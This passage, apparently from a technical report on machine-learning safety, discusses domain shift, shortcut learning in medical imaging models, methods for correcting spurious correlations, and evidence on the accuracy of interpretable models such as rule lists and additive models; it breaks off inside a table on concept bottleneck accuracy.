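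Using the model can also change the data that researchers use to evaluate it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt them to do both, which would make the model look more accurate. The recorded frequency of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests any such effect was small.

The test also has to match how staff use the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another evaluation of the second version, reports an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but only 0.62 for individual scores. At the threshold studied, the model gave about 24 false alerts for every true one.

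Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every health system test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the model's second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. Domain shift therefore affects simple models as well as opaque ones. If Epic had published the formula, however, hospitals could have read it and seen what the score relied on. The inputs included antibiotic orders, for example, so the score could rise because a clinician already suspected an infection.

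### Turning operating conditions into data requirements

Developers can prevent some of these surprises by defining the operational design domain carefully. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, describes how to do this for aviation. Developers first describe the conditions for the whole system, such as weather and airspace. They then write a more detailed description for the learned component, which includes properties of its sensors, such as the brightness of an image or the blur from a vibrating camera. (EASA uses "operational design domain" only for the component. The car industry uses the term for the whole vehicle.)

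*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the operating conditions in a table, with a range and a distribution for each parameter. For a pedestrian detector, the range for light might run from a moonless night to full sun, and the distribution would show how often each level occurs. The distribution matters because a test set of 95% daytime images can cover the whole range and still give a misleading error rate.

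The table then determines what data developers have to collect. EASA asks for data that are complete, meaning they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning they reflect the conditions of use. It also asks developers to set requirements for label accuracy, data origin and the separation of training data from test data. Experts in the system review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another.

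Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A data set that matches ordinary driving contains too few scenes of children running out at night in heavy rain to measure the model's error on them, and adding enough of these scenes makes the data set unrepresentative. Reporting results for each scenario, as the National Academies committee proposes, avoids the conflict, because developers can collect as many rare scenes as they need and then weight the results by how often each scenario occurs in real driving.

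The number of combinations is harder to deal with. If developers divide light into four levels, rain into three, distance into five and pedestrians into ten types, they get 600 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in one combination, they need about 300 independent scenes without an error, or 180,000 for all 600. Another parameter with five levels would raise the total to 900,000. The committee found that developers still need better tools for specifying and collecting such data.

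A model can have gaps inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its domain, while rare European signs are inside it but may appear too seldom in the training data for the model to learn them. Because of how the developers trained it, the model may also fail to learn signs that the data do cover.

The system also has to detect when it has left its domain. A car approved to drive itself only on motorways in clear daylight can check its position by satellite, but it may need a camera and a learned model to detect fog. If that model misses the fog, the car could keep driving itself in conditions nobody has tested it in.

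### Novel objects inside the domain

Even a car that stays within its operational design domain will meet things its developers never thought of. The domain's description can specify a dry road in daylight with other traffic, but not every object that might appear there. For example, a new type of vehicle can turn up without any change in light, weather or road. The National Academies committee calls such settings open worlds and includes medicine among them, since new diseases appear.

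Developers cannot solve this by collecting examples of novel objects, because once they train a model on an object, it is no longer novel to that model. They can vary the data more, for instance by changing the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, but they have to guess which kinds of variation will matter.

Developers can also add out-of-distribution detection, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, and test it on known objects that they kept out of training. The result predicts how well the detector will work on the road only if those objects are typical of the unknown objects that will appear there. The committee concludes that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

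## How models learn correlations that are not causes

Domain shift does the most damage when a model relies on something that merely happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. Researchers call a decision rule that uses such a spurious correlation a shortcut. A shortcut scores well as long as the test data contain the same correlation.

### Why training rewards any predictive feature

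In a causal graph, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Two chains of arrows describe a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays:

age → pneumonia → cloudy patch on the lung

pneumonia ← hospital → metal token in the corner of the image

Old age makes pneumonia more likely, and pneumonia produces the cloudy patch on an X-ray. The hospital is correlated with pneumonia only because of how people collected the data. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients, so more of its X-rays show pneumonia, and its staff place a distinctive metal token beside each patient. In the data combined from several hospitals, the token is correlated with pneumonia, although neither causes the other.

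Training reduces the average error, which depends only on how often each combination of input and label occurs. The direction of the arrows does not affect this error. A feature *z* can help reduce it if knowing *z* changes the probability of the label, so that *p*(*y* ∣ *z*) differs from *p*(*y*). This is true of the cause (age), the effect (the cloudy patch) and the by-product (the token).

A feature does not have to be a cause to be safe to use. Doctors diagnose from symptoms, which are effects of a disease. A pedestrian detector also works from effects, because the person in the road produces the pattern of pixels. What matters is whether the link holds in use. A symptom *z* stays reliable if, as under label shift,

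*q*(*z* ∣ *y*) = *p*(*z* ∣ *y*).

The symptom must appear as often in sick patients, and as often in healthy ones, as it did in the training data. If the disease becomes rarer, developers may have to adjust the model's probabilities, but the symptom still separates the sick from the healthy as well as before. Biology keeps the link between the disease and the cloudy patch stable, but the link between the disease and the token depends on one hospital's practices and no longer holds when the model moves to a hospital with different ones.

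### A marker that beats the true sign

Suppose half of all images show a disease. The true sign of the disease gives the right answer 85% of the time, and a marker on the image matches the label in 98% of the images. One model uses only the sign, and another uses only the marker.

| Accuracy | Sign model | Marker model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 85% | 98% |
| In use, marker placed at random | 85% | 50% |
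| In use, no image marked | 85% | 50%, with every case of the disease missed |

Developers who rely on the held-out test will choose the marker model, because it makes 200 errors in 10,000 test images and the sign model makes 1,500.

Combining the two features does not help either. If their errors are independent, the marker is right about nine times as often as the sign when the two disagree, so the most accurate yes-or-no rule always follows the marker.

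### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in real X-rays. They used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The team trained the same type of neural network on different hospitals' images and, as in the sepsis studies, used the AUC to measure how well it ranked patients.

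| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The network trained on both hospitals seems much the best because of its high combined score, which probably came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that does only this, and ignores the lungs, reaches an AUC of 0.861. When each hospital's images were tested separately, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the networks trained at one hospital.

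Another network, trained to recognise which hospital an image came from, correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens made the task easier, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

This shows that the hospital can be identified from the images, but not that the pneumonia network used that information. To test that, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899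 at the two hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.899 and 0.641.

A shortcut can also work at every hospital and still fail on the patients who need the model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that detects tubes could pass tests at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department. The test data therefore have to resemble the patients the model is for, and data from another hospital's archive may not.

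### Ink on the skin

Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin spots with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes an experiment on a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 spots with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

| Photographs | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | Harmless moles wrongly flagged, out of 107 |
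|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The comparison used the same moles with and without ink, so it is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between hospitals. Adding ink produced 41 more false alarms. The researchers suspect that most of the inked spots in the training images were melanomas. After cropping, there were fewer false alarms than in the photographs without ink, so something else around the moles may also have raised the scores.

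D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* why this shortcut would not lower a model's score on a held-out test. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the image. A model that ignored the ink would therefore score lower on held-out images, even though it would be more useful to a doctor who had not yet made a diagnosis.

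### Models with equal scores that behave differently

In other cases, a model that relies on the shortcut and one that relies on the true sign score equally well on the held-out test. In the earlier example, this would happen if the marker matched the label in only 85% of images. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models with about the same held-out score. Chance then partly determines which of these models the developers get.

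Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the copies averaged 19.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times that on the ordinary photographs. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

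Medical networks intended for real use had the same problem. When ten trained copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease were tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their scores varied more than on the ordinary test. Two copies whose probabilities were almost equally accurate on the familiar cameras differed markedly in that accuracy on the new one.

Developers have to repeat stress tests after every update, because the results for one trained network do not carry over to another, even one trained with the same code and data.

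Underspecification is easier to correct than a shortcut that improves the held-out score. When a task is underspecified, a model that uses the true sign can score as well as its rivals, so developers can choose it without losing held-out accuracy. In the example with the 98% marker, the model that uses the sign scores 13 percentage points lower, and developers have to justify choosing a model that appears worse.

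### Ways to train a shortcut away

Developers who know about a marker can sort their images into groups by label and marker. In the 98% example, 10,000 training images include 4,900 diseased images with the marker and 4,900 healthy ones without it. The marker predicts the wrong label in the other two groups, which have only 100 images each.

The simplest correction is to balance the groups. The marker then matches the label half the time, so only the sign helps predict the label. But balancing by discarding images leaves 400 of the 10,000. Deep feature reweighting keeps the trained network and retrains only its last layer on a balanced set. This relies on the network already detecting the true sign but giving it too little weight.

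Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, keeps all the images and changes what training minimises. It replaces the average error with the error in the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over *g* of *R*_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and *R*_g for the average error in group *g*. The marker model is wrong on every image in the two small groups, so its worst-group error is 100%, compared with 15% for the sign model. But a large network can memorise the few training images in the small groups and still rely on the marker for new ones. Developers try to prevent this by penalising large weights and stopping training early.

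Invariant risk minimisation needs no labels for the marker, only data from several environments, such as hospitals. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) divides the model into Φ, which extracts features from the input, and *w*, which turns those features into an answer. The objective is to

minimise over Φ and *w*: Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ),

subject to: *w* ∈ arg min over *v* of *R*ₑ(*v* ∘ Φ), for every training environment *e*.

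*R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*, and *v* stands for any alternative to *w*. The condition requires the same *w* to be the best choice in every environment.

Suppose an image with the marker has a 98% chance of showing the disease at one hospital and a 90% chance at another. No single *w* gives the best probabilities at both hospitals, so the condition excludes the marker. An image with the sign has an 85% chance of showing the disease at both hospitals, so Φ can keep the sign.

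The condition does not always separate good features from bad ones. If the marker matched 98% of labels at both hospitals, the condition would allow the marker. If half the patients had the disease at one hospital but only 10% at the other, a patient with the sign would have an 85% chance of having the disease at the first hospital and about a 39% chance at the second. The condition would exclude the sign, even though it is a stable symptom of the disease.

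The theory behind the method is also limited. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) explains that the guarantee for unseen environments covers linear models, and only under certain conditions. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case where the method selects a model that generalises worse than an alternative. It also notes that a model that is stable in principle can appear unstable in a finite sample.

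A newer approach creates the missing images. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to alter each picture slightly until a trained network's answer changes. An expert then examines the altered picture. If a diseased image has lost its marker but still shows the true sign of disease, the network's answer should not have changed. The developers then add the altered picture to the training data, still labelled "diseased", and retrain the network.

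The expert has to recognise the disease but does not need to know beforehand which marker to look for. This helps when there are several markers, because three yes-or-no markers and two labels make 16 groups, some of which may contain hardly any images to reweight.

### Early comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) was the first large independent comparison of the specialised methods. It introduced DomainBed, a test bed of seven datasets, each covering several domains, and found that careful ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods. Both researchers had also worked on invariant risk minimisation.

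Researchers have argued that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces. Developers usually choose the model that is most accurate on validation data, which they set aside for this purpose. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that these data often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so this choice can favour a model that relies on it.

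Later results vary with the task. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, tested several methods on pictures of birds in which the land or water background served as the shortcut. Accuracy in the worst group was 24% with ordinary training, 84% with invariant risk minimisation and 86% with Group DRO. Part of the gain may come from sampling, because the specialised methods drew examples evenly from the environments or groups, while ordinary training drew them at random. On a difficult set of synthetic dog pictures with changing backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group was 55% with ordinary training and only 35% with invariant risk minimisation.

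### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested corrections under harder conditions, with few images and a strong shortcut. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.) In four of their tasks, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images. Each task had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so the two groups in which the shortcut did not match the label each had eight training images and two validation images.

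The uncorrected networks behaved much like the marker model. In one task, a network had to find breast cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals, whose images differed in colour. It scored 99% on the validation images and 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size.

The table gives average accuracy across the four groups, then accuracy in the worst group, both in percent. In the second cancer row, only the cancer images were tied to one hospital, while images of healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals. The follicle task used a real data set in which the shortcut occurred naturally.

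| Task | Shortcut | No correction | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
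| Cancer or healthy tissue | Hospital's colour | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Same, only cancer tied to a hospital | Hospital's colour | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Stage of ovarian follicle | Size | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Counterexample generation had the highest average accuracy on six of the study's nine data sets. RR-ClArC came second overall. It finds the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the shortcut and trains the network to be less sensitive to it.

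None of the methods made the medical networks dependable. In the first cancer task, the network corrected with counterexamples was still wrong on more than half of the images in its worst group. In the second, the same method reduced accuracy on the worst group. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because the generated tissue images looked plausible and judging them properly takes a pathologist.

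All the methods except counterexample generation require labels showing which group each image belongs to, and developers rarely have them. The researchers tried to infer the labels by making heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each output and clustering similar maps. Even with much manual work, they obtained usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images assigned to one small group belonged there.

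Choosing the final model was just as difficult. When a small group has two validation images, a network that guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so developers who compare many settings will find some that look good by luck. In the smiling task with recovered labels, the version of RR-ClArC with the best validation score averaged only 57.0% in the test. Another of its twenty leading versions roughly matched the 68.7% reached by the version chosen with true labels.

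The ranking of the methods is less certain than these difficulties. Bender helped to develop counterexample generation, and a second network trained on balanced data replaced the human expert. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse training images that the network had mostly memorised, although its designers recommend new ones. The study also used only one network design, and each task had two classes and one intended shortcut.

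### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on more data makes networks more robust on average but does not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on a very large image collection. This network classified 55.5% of pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 19.7% for the standard classifier. But the copies' accuracy varied more on low-contrast photographs than on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points compared with 0.1.

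Foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks, are a more recent example. Bender and colleagues, citing studies of pathology foundation models, report that these models can still encode differences between scanners and laboratory procedures, which severely reduces diagnostic accuracy. A developer who adapts such a model to a small medical data set may therefore inherit a shortcut from data they have never seen.

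### How shift, shortcuts and opacity combine

Relying on a shortcut becomes dangerous when the data shift, because the shift can break the correlation behind the shortcut, and the model's opacity hides its reliance on that correlation. A shortcut does no harm while the correlation holds, and a model that relies on stable features can tolerate many kinds of shift.

Mount Sinai's images show how this could happen within one hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network that distinguished emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

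A pneumonia network could use the difference between two departments' scanners to make its predictions, which would improve its score on a held-out test at the same hospital. If the hospital then bought the same scanners for both departments, the link between scanner and pneumonia would be gone and the network could become less accurate, even though the patients were no different. Staff would have no obvious reason to test it again, and they could not find the dependence by reading the network's almost seven million parameters.

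Shortcuts make it harder to define an operational design domain. Developers can list conditions that would affect a person doing the same task, such as poor light or a blurred image, but a network that relies on a shortcut may also be sensitive to ink, tokens or the make of a scanner. The National Academies committee expects developers to test for spurious correlations. The ink experiment is a good template for such a test, but the researchers had to suspect the ink before they could design the experiment.

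## The case for interpretable models

Reviewers who can read a model may find a shortcut, such as the melanoma detector's use of ink, even if they didn't already suspect it. This is a strong reason to prefer interpretable models in safety work.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for interpretable models. It argues that developers should use models people can read for all high-stakes decisions, including those in medicine, criminal justice and energy supply, instead of building opaque models and explaining them afterwards. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the opaque model only 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a reviewer cannot tell which cases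 those are.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in US data, so an explanation that uses race could predict the model's outputs well. A judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

This argument proves that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, but not that such an explanation is useless. Supporters of post-hoc methods dispute the second claim.

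Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work, because developers need to know the field and solve harder computing problems, but argues that this work costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high. The article suggests two legal rules. The stronger would ban opaque models for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

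### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the output. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
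3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. A longer form gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

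A reviewer can read this whole model in a minute and question any part of it. For example, it predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences, but predicts arrest once she turns 21. The reviewer can ask whether anything real changes at 21 or whether the cut-off is an artefact of the data. Testers can also exercise every rule, so structural coverage is informative again, as it was for the hand-written alarm rule.

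CORELS looks for the list *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*).

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

A small decision tree is similar, since each path from the first test to an answer is a rule. But reading the path does not always show why the model gave its answer. Suppose a tree first tests whether the road is wet, then makes the car brake for objects within 30 metres on a wet road and within 20 metres on a dry one. For an object 15 metres away on a wet road, the path includes the wet road, although the car would have braked on a dry one too. *No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models need explaining,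 and that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. For a probability *p*, such as the risk of death, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Here β₀ is the baseline score, and each *f* is a curve showing how much one input raises or lowers the score. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. Developers can also add terms for pairs of inputs, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), and display each as a heat map. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this type.

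Suppose the baseline score is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. If a high fever adds one point, the score is −1.2 and the risk is about 23%.

A reviewer can compare each curve with what experts know about that input. A curve that falls where it should rise, or jumps at a round number, needs an explanation. If the model has no pair terms, the reviewer can also find its highest possible score by adding the highest points of all the curves. A verification tool might be unable to find the highest possible score of a large neural network.

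### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project decided not to use the networks on patients. Another method in the study produced readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

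The rule described the data correctly. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Asthma therefore raised the risk directly and lowered it through the extra care, and the data showed only the combined effect. Doctors who followed the model would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

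The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they worried that they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, because they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

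Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model has 46 curves for single features and 10 terms for pairs of features. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. The paper gives two ways to correct this without retraining: remove the asthma term, or have an expert redraw the graph so that asthma raises the score.

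The graphs also showed problems that the project had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because patients with these conditions received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, explains that nobody knew about the chest pain pattern because the old rule-based system had not learned a rule for it. People were therefore right to fear that the networks had learned other dangerous patterns.

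Another graph showed a recorded heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had entered all normal rates, from 40 to 120, as 0. If a hospital connected the model to a monitor that reported a normal rate of 80, the model would receive a value that never occurred in its training data.

A held-out test would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Caruana (2022) points out that a model scores better on such a test if it has learned patterns like this one. The uncorrected model would suit an insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care, but not a doctor deciding whom to admit. Caruana and colleagues report no trial of a corrected model on patients, so the case is evidence that experts can find and remove dangerous patterns, but not that the resulting model is safe.

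### Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

Rule lists and additive models need meaningful inputs, such as age or heart rate. For images, designers instead try to build an interpretable step into a neural network.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. During training, it selects typical parts of each species, such as the head of a blue jay. For a new image, it measures how similar some part of the image is to each of these prototypes, and calculates

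score for species *k* = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ × *s*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is the similarity to prototype *j* and *w*ₖⱼ is the weight of that prototype for species *k*. Since the network actually uses the prototypes to reach its answer, they are not a separate explanation that might misrepresent it.

A reviewer can object to a prototype that shows snow instead of a bear. But the similarity scores still come from an opaque network. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital. A prototype network trained on these X-rays could therefore display a patch of ordinary lung as its prototype while responding to a trace of the scanner that no radiologist would notice.

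A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first estimates whether the image contains certain named concepts, such as a black wing, and the second predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

image *x* → concepts *c* → answer *y*.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, describes the two main versions of the concept bottleneck model. A hard bottleneck passes on a yes or no for each concept, and a soft one passes on a probability.

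This design lets developers set and test a separate requirement for each concept. When the model fails, they can see whether it misjudged a concept or drew the wrong conclusion from correct ones. They cannot check these two stages separately in an ordinary network, whose layers are unnamed. Users can also correct a concept while the model is running. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. In a standard bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Park's version also updates related concepts, so confirming a bird's black crown makes a black throat more likely.

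### Why an accurate readable model might exist

Rudin disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Part of the argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

*R*(ε) = all models *f* with error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + ε,

where *f*\* is the most accurate model and ε is the loss of accuracy that developers will accept. Because data are finite, very different models often have similar error rates, and the set can be large. A large and varied set, Rudin reasons, probably contains some simple models.

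Rudin argues that when many models are equally good, developers are free to choose one they can understand. D'Amour and colleagues treat this abundance of models as a danger, because chance partly determines which one developers get.

By this argument, a readable model probably exists, but this is not guaranteed, so developers have to search for one. A shortcut can also keep the safer model out of the set. In the earlier example, the model that used the true sign of disease scored 13 percentage points below the one that used the marker, so it would not qualify if developers accepted a loss of five points.

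### Accuracy on tabular data

Tabular data, such as patient records, have a row for each case and a column for each named feature. The pneumonia study supports Rudin on such data. The additive model with pair terms had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, an opaque method that combines many small trees. The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model and boosted trees both had AUCs within 0.001 of 0.783. However, that additive model had more than 4,000 terms, so checking the whole model would be far harder for a reviewer than checking its reasons for one patient.

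*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on far more people. It compares ten types of model trained on 442,067 responses to a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89. But two of the features were a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often follow a heart attack and so reveal the answer. Without them, the AUCs ranged from 0.840 to 0.844, with the EBM at 0.843 and the best opaque model at 0.844. Removing the two features lowered the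 AUC by more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

On other data sets, using an interpretable model more clearly reduces performance. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one, and describes the difference as a real loss.

The broadest comparison comes from TabArena, a benchmark that ranks methods across 51 data sets. *TabAbax* (2026) gives its results as of November 2026 for 99 methods, including tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on many tables and then apply to new ones. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means a method should win on about ten data sets for every one it loses. The last column below shows how much lower the best method's error on each data set was, on average, than the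 listed method's.

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Average rank | Lower error of best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 6 | 4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,400 | 40 | 17% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 55 | 21% |
| Random forest | No | 1,173 | 64 | 23% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 80 | 34% |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of data sets and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The best method's lead over the EBM has grown from 277 points, when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, to 703 now. The heart attack study did not include the newest foundation models, and the two older ones it tested now rank close to the EBM.

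Elo counts wins regardless of their margin, so the error column better shows how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The EBM's 21% is much closer to CatBoost's 17% than to the linear model's 34%. If error means 1 − AUC, reducing it by 21% would raise an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.92. That gain could save lives in some uses, but in others a mistake like the one about asthma would do more harm than the gain would prevent, and the benchmark does not penalise such mistakes.

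The result also depends on which readable model developers try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods, but no opaque ones, on 216 data sets. The EBM was the most accurate overall. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did about as well at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no questions, the ranking below the EBM was not stable. Developers who try only one readable method may therefore overestimate how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable model.

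Some researchers try to make foundation models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts by taking a weighted average of the answers for past cases. It shows the weights, so a reviewer can see which cases determined a prediction, but a neural network still computes how similar the cases are. The model's accuracy was 82.88% over 55 data sets, within 0.2% of the opaque version.

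### Accuracy on images

Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from, though harder to train. The evidence for concept bottlenecks is less favourable. Park measured how accurately different versions classified images.

| Images | Soft bottleneck | Hard bottleneck | Park's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 67.5 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
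| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 69.6 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 39.3 | 38.0 | 40.0 |

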